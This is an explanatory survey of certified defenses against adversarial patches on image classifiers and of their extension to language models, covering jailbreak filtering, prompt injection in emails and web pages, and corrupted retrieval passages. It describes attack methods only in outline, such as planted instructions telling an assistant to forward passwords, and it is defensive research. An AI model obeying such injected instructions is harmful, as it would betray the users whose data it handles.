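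When the split comes after the last layer, only a simple classification step runs repeatedly, so the defense is almost as fast as the undefended network. Its certified accuracy is about 14 percentage points lower than PatchCleanser's, partly because the restricted layers produce less informative features and partly because a mask has to hide whole strips. PatchCURE gave defenders a range of options between a slow defense with strong certificates and a fast one with weaker certificates, but it did not improve much on PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. Its best version reached 61.6%, at two pictures per second.

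### Can one round of masks be enough?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that uses only one round of masks. It reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, the latter more than 13 points above PatchCleanser. This is a large advance if these are certificates of recovery.

CertMask places its masks so densely that every possible patch lies inside at least k of them, where k is 6 in the main experiments. For a 32-pixel patch, the masks are 48 pixels wide and spaced about 5 pixels apart horizontally and 8 pixels apart vertically. Masks that run over an edge continue on the opposite side. CertMask emphasizes that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, not to its square. But by the paper's formula, this arrangement needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks never needs more than 666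 classifier runs.

CertMask classifies each masked copy. If all the copies get the same label, it returns that label. If the labels differ and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class. The idea seems to be that the k copies without the patch will all get the true label, and the patch will make the classifier give other labels to the rest.

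The rule fails if even one of the other copies also gets the true label. For example, suppose there are 12 masks, k = 2, and the image is a photograph of a panda with a patch on it. The two copies whose masks hide the patch are labeled "panda". If the other ten are all labeled "sloth bear", "panda" appears exactly twice and the rule returns it. But if one of those ten is also labeled "panda", the count is three for "panda" and nine for "sloth bear". No class appears exactly twice, so the rule returns "sloth bear".

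An attacker who knows the rule can aim for this outcome, and it may also happen by accident. A mask 5 pixels away from one that hides the patch may leave only a 5-pixel strip of the patch exposed. If that strip is too small to fool the classifier, the copy gets the true label and spoils the count.

The number of masks that hide the patch is not always k, either. A 48-pixel mask can contain a 32-pixel patch at 17 starting positions. With masks 8 pixels apart, a patch whose top edge lines up with the top of a mask is inside three rows of masks instead of two, so at least nine masks hide it instead of six. If the attacker then gets one wrong label for all the remaining copies, the attacker wins, because no class appears exactly six times.

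A certificate would need a condition that excludes these cases, but none of the paper's four theorems contains one. They show when a mask contains a patch, how many masks are needed to cover every location once or k times, and that one way of arranging the masks uses at most twice the minimum number. None involves the classifier's labels or the rule for choosing among them. The paper refers to a certification procedure but does not specify it. The version Lyu and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026 has the same rule and refers readers to the longer version for the proofs. Nobody appears to have published a correction or reply.

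A better rule for counting the labels would not solve the problem. Suppose the classifier correctly labels every single-mask copy of a clean panda picture and of a clean bear picture. An attacker puts a patch in the top left corner of the panda picture. The copies whose mask hides the patch are still labeled "panda", but in the worst case the attacker can choose the labels of all the others and makes them "bear". Another attacker puts a patch in the bottom right corner of the bear picture. The copies whose mask hides this patch are still labeled "bear", and the attacker changes the labels of the copies with the top left corner masked to "panda" and leaves the rest as "bear". Both pictures now produce the same labels, so any rule that uses only these labels must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. PatchCleanser can tell them apart because it also classifies copies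 with both corners masked, which show a clean panda in one case and a clean bear in the other.

### What a single round can certify

Detection is certified for a picture if the classifier labels it correctly with any one mask applied. The detector raises an alarm whenever a masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked picture. If a patch changes the unmasked picture's label, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the true label, which triggers the alarm.

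According to *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022), McCoyd and colleagues were the first to certify the detection of patches. According to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), all but one of the certified detectors it reviews are based on agreement between predictions under single masks.

CertMask's 75.5% is close to what such detectors achieve. In the PatchCURE experiments, two detectors based on vision transformers certified 74.3% and 74.6% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch. This suggests that CertMask's figure may count pictures whose label stays correct under every single mask, although the CertMask paper does not say so. If so, the figure is evidence for certified detection but not for certified recovery.

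The highest recovery result with a complete proof is then 64.9%, with a clean accuracy of 82.4%. Lyu and colleagues quote these figures for PatchCleanser's method combined with Greedy Cutout training. In October 2026, *MRCert*, by Zhou and colleagues, still treated PatchCURE as the state of the art among masking defenses and did not compare its results with CertMask. When Zhou and colleagues ran PatchCURE themselves, it certified 53.4% of ImageNet pictures against a 32-pixel patch.

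### What must remain visible

Double masking can certify a picture only if its label is still recognizable with any two masked regions hidden, which depends on what the picture shows as well as on the classifier. PatchCleanser certified all test pictures of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of those of screens and of Appenzellers, a breed of dog. Certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. By construction, at least one mask completely hides any object small enough to fit inside the patch, so the classifier has to predict that object's label from the background alone.

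*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 photographs of German road signs, with 36 masks and a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A normally trained ResNet-50 recognized 99.2% of the signs without a defense, but PatchCleanser could certify only 4.8%. For a smaller network, it could certify 1.7% of all the signs and none of the 651 speed-limit signs. The smaller network's error rate was about 3% with a mask near the edge of the picture, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the center, because these masks hide the digits or symbol that distinguish one sign from another.

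Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the defense's own masks, choosing central masks more often. The ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while its clean accuracy with the defense fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still applied because it holds for any classifier. The researchers also tested the defense against actual patches optimized to fool the undefended networks. With normal training, the defense lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked signs from 76.6% to 74.6% because the network misread so many masked copies. After the new training, accuracy with the defense was 85.7%.

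Training can teach a network to use whatever the masks leave visible, such as the edge of a digit. But if two masks hide everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, the masked pictures of the two signs are identical, so the classifier has to give them the same label. At most one of the signs can then be certified.

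## What does an image certificate leave uncovered in use?

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean, labeled test photographs, but a camera in use supplies unlabeled pictures that may already contain a patch. The standard masking check cannot certify a picture on which an attack has succeeded, even if the defense then returns the right label. Newer defenses can certify such pictures or raise an alarm, but they lose accuracy or interrupt normal operation more often. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the patch, and few cover outputs other than labels.

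### Why an attacked picture fails the check

PatchCleanser, the double-masking defense, certifies a test picture if the classifier gives it the true label under every pair of masks. In use, the true label is unknown, so a natural substitute is the classifier's label for the unmasked picture. The picture then passes the check if no pair of masks changes that label. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues proved that if a clean picture passes this check, no patched version of it that fools the classifier can pass.

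To prove this, suppose a clean photograph of a panda passes the check, so every masked copy is labeled "panda". An attacker then adds a patch that changes the label of the whole picture to "sloth bear". One of the masks hides the patch, so the copy with that mask is identical to the same masked copy of the clean photograph and is still labeled "panda". That label differs from "sloth bear", so the attacked picture fails the check.

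PatchCleanser still returns "panda" here, because its recovery guarantee holds. But the user cannot tell this answer from one without a proof. A machine that acts only on certified labels would stop working as soon as someone attacked it.

Column voting avoids this problem. If the winning label leads by more than 2Δ votes on the live picture, it would survive any patch-sized change, including the one that restores the original. Zhou and colleagues credit this argument to Yatsura and colleagues (2023). But the attack may already have cut the lead by 2Δ, so a certificate is guaranteed after an attack only if the lead on the clean picture is more than 4Δ. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, that means a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. In the MRCert experiments, a voting defense could guarantee certificates after an attack for only 12.1% of ImageNet pictures.

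### Clean, patched once or patched twice

MRCert keeps the masks but adapts their number to the picture. It goes through these steps and stops at the first one that succeeds:

1. If no pair of masks changes the label of the unmasked picture, treat the picture as clean and return that label.
2. Look for one mask under which the label stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there is one, treat the picture as patched once and return the label under that mask.
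3. Look for two masks under which the label stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there are such masks, treat the picture as patched twice and return their label.
4. Otherwise, return the label of the unmasked picture.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if it also stays the same under any three masks. A label from step 2 gets one if it stays the same when any three masks are added to the first. Labels from the last two steps never get one.

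To see why this works for step 2, suppose that mask M gives "panda" on a live picture and that no three additional masks change this. Some mask N hides the patch. With M and N applied, the live picture is identical to the clean original, so the original also has the label "panda" under M, N and any two further masks. When MRCert runs on the original, it returns the label under zero, one or two masks, and that label must stay the same when any two more are added. Adding M and N gives "panda", so the returned label must be "panda". Step 4 cannot occur, because M and N would already have passed.

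The certificate proves that MRCert gives the live picture the same label it would have given the clean one. If MRCert would have mislabeled the clean picture, the certified label is wrong. The proof also assumes that every live picture is either clean or a clean picture with one patch.

If the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under any four masks, every version of it with one patch gets the right label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues found that 38.7% of ImageNet pictures meet this condition for 16-pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the picture, and 15.6% meet it for 32-pixel patches.

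They also attacked 500 photographs with 16-pixel patches. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the patched pictures that fooled the undefended classifier. PatchCURE certified none of them, as the theorem requires. The 35.1% was measured against one attack, which was optimized without regard to the masking, whereas the 38.7% is a proven share of all clean pictures.

PatchCURE nevertheless labeled more of the 500 patched pictures correctly, 67.6% to MRCert's 62.4%. With 32-pixel patches the gap was wider, at 62.2% to 49.0%. MRCert is therefore the better choice only where the system has to identify which individual answers are reliable.

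### What an alarm costs

The usual certified detector raises an alarm if any single mask changes the label. It certifies only pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every mask. If the classifier labels a panda "sloth bear" when a mask hides its face, an attacker can put the patch over the face and try to make the classifier label all the other masked copies "sloth bear" too. If this succeeds, the labels agree and the detector raises no alarm.

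HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, closes this gap by using the classifier's confidence, a score between 0 and 1. The alarm also sounds if the confidence for any masked copy is below a threshold. A clean picture is certifiable if every wrongly labeled masked copy has a confidence below that threshold. In the panda example, suppose the classifier labels the copy with the face masked "sloth bear" with a confidence of 0.6. The mask would hide a patch over the face, so the confidence for this copy would stay at 0.6 and trigger the alarm if the threshold were 0.8.

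The table shows results for ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. The classifier's clean accuracy is 82.5%. The false alarm column is a percentage of the clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and the other columns are percentages of all pictures.

| Detector | Certified accuracy | False alarms | Certified and no alarm when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement only | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
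| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

As the threshold rises, HiCert certifies more pictures but lets fewer through without an alarm. Its certified accuracy includes clean pictures that set off the alarm. A detector that always sounded the alarm would certify everything and be useless, so certified accuracy for detection means little without the false-alarm rate. The extra alarms do catch many of the classifier's mistakes. With a threshold of 0.8, 97.5% of the clean pictures that pass without an alarm have the right label, compared with 91.3% for label agreement alone.

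When the alarm sounds, the system must not act on the label and needs a fallback, such as a human inspector, a different sensor or a safe default like slowing down. With a threshold of 0.8, the fallback would have to handle about 57% of clean pictures, and an attacker could add to that by setting off alarms deliberately. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several photographs in quick succession to cope with false alarms. That is risky if the system accepts the first photograph that raises no alarm, because the attacker then needs to succeed on only one.

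### When the assumed patch is wrong

If the real patch is too big for the masks, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing alerts the operator. HiCert may give no warning, and MRCert may even certify the attacker's label.

The certificate limits the patch's size in pixels, but the size of a printed sticker in pixels depends on its distance from the camera. A sticker that appears 32 pixels wide from ten meters away appears about 64 pixels wide from five meters, so a mask set sized for the first distance is too small at the second.

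The proof also fails if a thin strip sticks out from every mask, or if no single mask hides both of two stickers. As with PatchCleanser, the defender can plan for such cases by adding masks or changing their shape. When Zhou and colleagues adapted HiCert to two patches and to rectangles of any shape, its certified accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, and false alarms rose somewhat. Certified accuracy drops much more for recovery defenses. In the MRCert experiments, neither PatchCURE nor the voting defense could certify any picture against two 48-pixel patches.

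### A stable label on a false picture

A valid certificate for a picture received in use proves only that the picture's label is stable, and does not prove that the picture is genuine. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) demonstrated this for certificates against faint changes spread over the whole picture. The threat model limits the total size of the change, and the certificate gives a radius within which no change can alter the label.

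The attack exceeds the limit but keeps the change smooth and nearly free of color shifts, so people hardly notice it. One of the attacked defenses adds random noise to many copies of the picture and computes the radius from how strongly their labels agree. The attacker therefore optimizes the change until most of the noisy copies get the same wrong label. In one example, the altered picture received a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures had larger average radii than untouched ones at every noise level tested.

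These certificates were mathematically correct, since no small change to the altered picture would have changed its label. Patch certificates have the same limitation, although the experiments did not involve patches. If someone fills a camera's view with a printed photograph of a panda, the defense may well certify "panda".

### Several labels at once

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) handles images with several labels, such as a street scene containing a dog, a bicycle and several people. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each one. The classifier predicts all the labels in a single run, so they can share the same masked copies of the image with little extra computation.

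Jacob and colleagues compute a worst case by counting every uncertified answer as an error. They can tighten this estimate if the attacker has only one patch. For example, an image's "dog" and "bicycle" labels might be vulnerable only to a patch at the bottom left, and its "people" label only to one near the top. None of the three is certified individually, but one patch cannot be in both places, so at least one label must remain correct.

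On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, the undefended classifier had an average precision of 91.1%. This score summarizes what share of the reported objects are really there as the classifier reports more of the objects present. With the defense on, the score was 85.3% on clean pictures and guaranteed to be at least 44.9% under any attack with a patch covering 2% of the picture. The guaranteed score fell to nearly zero for patches covering 32%. Small objects, which are common in these scenes, are again hard to certify.

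### Models that answer in words or act

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in words. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, so counting identical outputs doesn't work. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add noise to many copies of the picture, use another language model to group the resulting answers by meaning, and select the largest group. Their certificate covers small changes across the whole picture but not a patch of arbitrary pixels. It also requires the grouping model to be wrong less than half the time.

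*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) also uses random noise, but its guarantee covers an earlier stage, the features that a model computes from the picture. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying a whole system, including how it follows instructions, remains difficult, and current guarantees largely don't cover attacks that take control of a model.

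The closest extension of double masking to a system that acts is *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which certifies robot models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Movements are continuous, so two masked copies of the input rarely produce exactly the same one. CertVLA therefore accepts a movement computed under one mask if no second mask changes it more than slightly. One of those second masks hides the patch, so the accepted movement must be close to one the attacker could not influence.

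Lu and colleagues set the tolerance using runs without an attack. With a looser tolerance, the robot rejects fewer normal runs, but an attacker can shift its movements further. If every step passes, the certificate covers the whole run, even if the patch moves between steps. It does not prove that the robot completes its task, which also requires that the robot can succeed using the masked pictures.

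There appears to be no published certificate of this kind for computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading screenshots. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested computer-use agents and browser agents on 306 cases in which web pages displayed malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded in up to 51% of cases against computer-use agents and up to 100% against browser agents, and existing defenses helped little. *SnapGuard* (2026) proposes a detector that examines the raw screenshot, but this type of detector doesn't provide proof that it will catch every attack.

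One test page in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) has a sign-in pop-up whose "Continue" button links to malware. Such a pop-up can take up far more than 2% of the screen, so the masks would have to be large. But the button or price that the agent needs for its real task may be tiny, and a large mask would hide it, just as the central masks hid the digits on the speed-limit signs that Saxena and colleagues tested.

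## Can removing spans of text certify a language model's decision?

Deleting planted text removes its influence, just as covering a sticker in an image does. A defender can delete different parts of a text in turn and compare the model's decisions. The best-known certificate of this kind protects the "harmful" label of a harmful request, but a prompt injection starts from a harmless document. Most other certificates for text tolerate changes to only a few tokens, while even a short injected instruction has about a dozen. Masks long enough to hide a whole instruction can protect a decision about a document if the model can still make that decision with parts of the document missing.

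### Erasing tokens until the request reappears

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, set out to stop jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and adds text to a harmful request to make the model answer it. The added text can look like nonsense. An automated search had found 20-token suffixes that made GPT-3.5 comply with up to 84% of harmful requests.

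Their defense, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or safe. The defender chooses a maximum erase length d. To guard against text added at the end, the defender runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these d + 1 texts harmful, the defense rejects the prompt.

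The guarantee holds because one of the shortened texts is the original request whenever the attacker added at most d tokens. If the filter labels that request harmful, the defense rejects the attacked prompt, whichever tokens the attacker added.

The certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without an attack. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on 520 requests. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests. These figures are the same for every erase length.

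The defense rejects some safe prompts. At an erase length of 20, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version accepted 98%. These results are from 2023, and the prompts averaged only about 15 tokens.

The filter can reject a safe prompt because a harmless text may contain a harmful one. For example, removing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a question about building a bomb. The more shortened texts the filter checks, the more likely it is to reject one of them. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by telling Llama 2 to label incomplete requests "not harmful" and by training DistilBERT on fragments of safe prompts.

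A majority vote over the shortened texts would cause fewer false alarms, but Kumar and colleagues showed that it could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes because it only has to prevent harmful requests from passing as safe.

If the attacker can insert a block of text anywhere, the defender has to erase every block of up to d tokens, or every combination of up to d tokens if the attacker can scatter single tokens through the prompt. The table shows how many texts the filter must check for a 1,000-token prompt.

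| Where the attacker adds tokens | Growth for n tokens | Checks for d = 6 | Checks for d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 7 | 51 |
| In one block anywhere | nd | 5,986 | 48,776 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | about 10¹⁵ | about 10⁸⁵ |

Even for the short prompts in the experiments, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens. Covering one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took only 0.3 seconds.

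The certificate also preserves the "harmful" label when the added text changes what the request means. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. The whole prompt is arguably harmless, but erase-and-check still rejects it.

### An injection starts from a harmless document

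Suppose a user receives an email saying that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday. An attacker adds a sentence to it telling the assistant to forward the user's passwords. The defender runs erase-and-check with a filter trained to recognize such instructions.

One of the shortened texts is the original email. The filter correctly labels it safe, but the proof works only if the filter labels it harmful. Most of the other texts contain some or all of the attacker's sentence, and whether the filter catches it depends on the wording. The theorem doesn't rule out that the attacker can keep rewriting the sentence until the filter misses it in every version.

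Reversing the rule doesn't help. If the defense accepted an email whenever at least one shortened version looked safe, every injection of up to d tokens would be accepted, because one of the shortened versions is always the harmless original.

Kumar and colleagues don't certify that a safe prompt will keep its "safe" label under attack. They argue that users have no reason to make their own prompts look harmful. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but in an injection someone other than the user adds the text. An attacker could post a question about bomb-making under a competitor's product page to make the filter block the whole page.

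A certificate against injection must prove that added text cannot change the decision the model makes about the original document, such as whether an email reports a late delivery. The defender doesn't know in advance whether the right answer is yes or no, so a rule that favors one answer will not work.

### Double masking on a document

Double masking can certify a language model's decision, because its proof holds for any input that the defender can partly hide. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about a 1,000-token document, and an attacker can overwrite up to 50 adjacent tokens. If the masks start 50 tokens apart, each must be 50 + 50 − 1 = 99 tokens long, and 20 masks are enough to cover the overwritten span wherever it falls. Certifying the document takes 210 runs of the model, one for each of the 20 single masks and 190 pairs. If the model gives the correct answer every time,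 no overwrite of up to 50 adjacent tokens can change the answer that double masking returns.

Inserted text makes certification harder because it shifts everything after it. Suppose an attacker inserts 30 tokens, and a 99-token mask starting at token 200 hides them all. That mask removes only 69 original tokens. A second mask starting at token 600 then removes text that started at token 570 in the original document, where none of the 20 masks starts. The resulting copy therefore differs from every masked copy of the clean document that the defender checked.

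The certificate has to include these cases too. There are about 400 for each length of inserted text, one for each combination of which two masks the defender applies and which of them hides the injection. Covering all lengths up to 50 tokens takes about 20,000 runs instead of 210. Only certification needs these extra runs. When the defense is in use, answering a question about a document still takes about 20 runs if all the copies agree, and about 200 at most.

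A more basic limit is that the model must still be able to answer correctly with text masked. Two masks can hide up to a fifth of the document. A model can probably still tell whether a long review is favorable, because evidence for that is spread over the whole text. But if a meeting's change to Thursday appears in only one sentence, some mask hides that sentence, and the model can only guess the day. For the change to stay visible, it would have to appear in at least three places, far enough apart that two masks cannot hide them all.

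No other defense could solve this problem from the text alone. Suppose an attacker inserts an equally plausible sentence that moves the meeting to Friday. The resulting email is identical to an honest email about Friday into which an attacker has inserted the Thursday sentence. Any defense must give the same answer in both cases, so it gives the wrong day in one of them.

### Keeping a random sample of tokens

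Most certificates for text are designed for attackers who change scattered words, for example by replacing them with synonyms. They are adapted from the defense against scattered pixel changes that preceded column voting. Each vote is the model's prediction from a random sample of k of the n tokens, with the rest masked.

Suppose the attacker has altered r tokens. The probability that a sample contains none of them is

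ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. When a sample misses all the altered tokens, the model receives the same input as it would without the attack and gives the same label. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use this to prove that an attack can change any label's share of the votes by at most 1 − ρ. The winning label is safe if its lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ), which is the 2Δ rule from column voting with shares in place of counts. As with scattered pixels, the certificate holds only with high probability.

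If each sample keeps 20 tokens of a 200-token text, the probability that it contains none of five altered tokens is about 0.59. To be certified, the winning label then needs a lead of more than 0.82 of the votes, which means about 91% of the votes if there are only two labels. With 50 altered tokens, the probability falls to about 0.002, so almost every sample contains some of the attacker's text.

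A lead cannot exceed 1, so a certificate is possible only if ρ is above one half. The table shows the largest number of altered tokens the vote can certify in a 200-token text in the best case, when every sample of the clean text gets the same label.

| Tokens kept in each sample | Most altered tokens a certificate can cover |
|---|---|
| 140 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 58 |

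A certificate against 50 altered tokens would require the model to classify the text from two random tokens at a time.

An injected instruction is usually one continuous passage, so the defender can do much better by replacing random samples with windows of adjacent tokens, the text equivalent of columns. A 200-token text has 200 windows of 20 tokens if they wrap around the end. Fifty adjacent altered tokens touch 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 of these windows, or about 35%, but 99.8% of random 20-token samples. If all the windows agree on the clean text, the vote can certify the decision against up to 80 adjacent altered tokens, compared with six for random samples.

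An insertion does less damage to this vote than an overwrite because all the original text is still there. When the attacker inserts 50 tokens, the text grows to 250 tokens and has 250 windows, 69 of which contain injected text. Only the 19 original windows that spanned the insertion point disappear. The winner therefore needs a lead of more than 19 + 69 = 88 votes, compared with more than 138 for an overwrite of the same length.

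However, each vote is based on only 20 tokens, about one sentence. That may be enough to recognize spam, but not to check whether the total on an invoice matches the items listed above it.

### Deleting tokens to cover insertions

Masking tokens in place certifies a decision only against substitutions, since an insertion changes the length of the text. Randomly deleting tokens also certifies it against insertions and deletions. If a sample deletes every inserted token, the remaining text is a sample of the original.

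Suppose the defender deletes each token with probability q, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes on the clean text. If an attacker inserts r tokens, all r are deleted in a fraction qʳ of the samples, so the label keeps at least qʳp of the votes. With q = 0.9 and a unanimous vote on the clean text, the guaranteed share is 53% after six insertions and 48% after seven. To guarantee a majority after 50 insertions, the defender would have to delete about 98.6% of the tokens, leaving about 14 tokens of a 1,000-token document or three of a 200-token one.

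Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens before a classifier fails. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts, so that a sample keeps roughly the same number of tokens from a long text as from one of average length. This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the deletion rate.

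Huang and colleagues tested the method on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods, it raised the average certified radius (the largest number of changes for which a certificate holds) by more than 50%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by no more than two percentage points.

They also report that the number of altered texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that corresponds to only about five more changed tokens, because each additional change multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

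### How large are the published certificates?

Wang and colleagues certified ChatGPT-3.5's decisions with an average radius of 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for math problems. These figures are generous because they apply only to changes made after a language model has shortened each text to its most important words. Changing one word of the original could alter which words the language model keeps, and the certificate doesn't cover this.

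Chen and colleagues certified language models that detect harmful requests. The defender makes many noisy copies of a request, masking each token with a probability of 10% or replacing it with a random one. On 50 harmful requests, the average certified radius for GPT-4o was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement.

These radii depend on an extremely sensitive detector, which sounds an alarm if it flags more than about 5 in 100,000 noisy copies. Suppose the attacker alters four tokens. The noise masks all four in 10 of every 100,000 copies, and these copies look the same as they would without the attack. If the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request, it must still flag at least these 10, which is enough for an alarm. With five altered tokens, it is guaranteed to flag only 1 in 100,000, which is too few. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%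 or 50% of the copies, the average radius fell to zero.

The radii are small partly because the requests are short. Changing one word can turn a question about building a bomb into one about building a shed, and a good detector should change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could change in each request without any risk of removing its harmful meaning. The average was 2.12, and GPT-4o's certificates were close to this limit. When they repeated each request five times in one prompt, the estimate rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best average radius for the smaller model Llama-3-8B was only 6.84. Like erase-and-check, these certificates protect the "harmful" label, so they wouldn't apply to an injection even if their radii were larger.

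Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report a much larger average radius of 14.6 tokens for certified semantic smoothing, a method that keeps a random 70% of the tokens in the user's request and never removes the developer's instructions. The paper's proof doesn't support this figure. It shows that the winner's lead must be greater than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem requires only 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. A sample that keeps 70% of the tokens misses a single altered token 30% of the time, so ρ is 0.3 and the lead would have to be greater than 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the method cannot certify a request against even one altered token.

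The theorem's weaker condition doesn't explain the reported radius either. With Cheng and colleagues' 100,000 samples, it would allow at most seven tokens. The method may still be useful in practice. It cut the success rate of one known attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result was measured only against that attack and is not a certificate.

SmoothLLM, another jailbreak defense, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. Its original guarantee assumes that an attacker's suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* and found that attacks gradually became less successful as more characters changed, but did not stop working.

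They therefore assume only that a suffix with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε, which they estimate from known attacks. In their example, k is 6, ε is 5%, and ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. This is a prediction about attacks that resemble the tested ones, not a worst-case certificate, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. A suffix that looks like nonsense may fail after a few typos, but a model can often still read a plainly worded instruction with several wrong letters.

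Even a short injected instruction can exceed all the valid average radii given above. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) attacked language models with an eleven-word instruction to skip a multiple-choice question and give a particular answer. A certificate for two or three changed words does not cover this instruction. Double masking and window voting can cover it, but only for questions the model can answer from the remaining text.

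Resistance to small changes is not good evidence of resistance to injection either. *DecisionRobust* (2026) measured both in 30 models that make decisions based on text. Small wording changes succeeded 11.4% of the time against the model that resisted them best, but injected instructions got the same model to make the attacker's chosen decision in 55.3% of cases.

Someone who controls a web page can write 500 tokens as easily as 50, which is a reason to count corrupted documents instead of tokens.

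## Can reading documents separately and combining the answers certify retrieval?

A system that answers questions from retrieved passages can have the language model read each passage in a separate run and then combine the answers. A malicious passage, however long, can corrupt only one of those answers. If enough benign passages agree, an attacker who controls a fixed number of passages cannot change the result. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to build RobustRAG, the closest text counterpart to column voting on images. Separate reading makes it hard to answer questions that depend on several documents, so some later defenses let the model read passages together again. The proofs for these defenses mostly concern which passages the model reads, not the answer it gives.

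### One vote per passage

The retriever, the system's search component, returns k passages ranked by relevance. Xiang and colleagues allow the attacker to inject up to k' malicious passages with any content at any rank. The attacker knows the question, the document collection, the model's weights and the defense. Each injected passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list, so the k − k' highest-ranked honest passages always remain.

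Xiang and colleagues call their strategy isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question once from each of the k passages, seeing only that passage, and the defender combines the answers. The model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input always produces the same answer. An attack therefore cannot change the answers from the remaining honest passages.

For a multiple-choice question, the defender takes a vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winner among the remaining honest passages, and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most k' votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if

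n₁ > n₂ + k'.

Suppose the question is which of four cities will host a congress. The retriever returns ten passages. Five name Lyon, three name Porto, and two, including the lowest-ranked one, name no city. An attacker injects one passage that displaces the lowest-ranked one, so Lyon leads 5 to 3 among the nine original passages that remain. The injected passage names Porto, but Lyon still wins 5 to 4.

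Column voting requires a lead of more than twice the number of affected votes, because a patch can switch each affected vote from the winner to the runner-up. An injected passage can also remove a vote for the winner by displacing an honest passage, but the defender knows which passage that is and has already left it out of the count.

The defender loses this advantage if the attacker can alter passages already on the list, for example by editing a highly ranked wiki page. In the worst case, the attacker alters k' passages that supported the winner, so the lead among all k honest passages must be more than 2k', as in column voting. Lyon's lead of 5 to 3 is then too small, because the attacker can make it a 4 to 4 tie by altering one passage.

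As with live pictures, a lead of more than 2k' on a live question proves that the original passages would have given the same answer.

### Voting on keywords

Free-text answers rarely match word for word. One passage may lead to the answer "Lyon" and another to "It will take place in Lyon, France", so a vote on whole answers would split. RobustRAG's first solution is to count keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or says that it doesn't know.
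2. The defender extracts the informative words from each answer, such as names, nouns and numbers, along with phrases made of several such words in a row. The defender then counts how many answers contain each word or phrase. Repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count.
3. The defender keeps every word or phrase whose count reaches a threshold.
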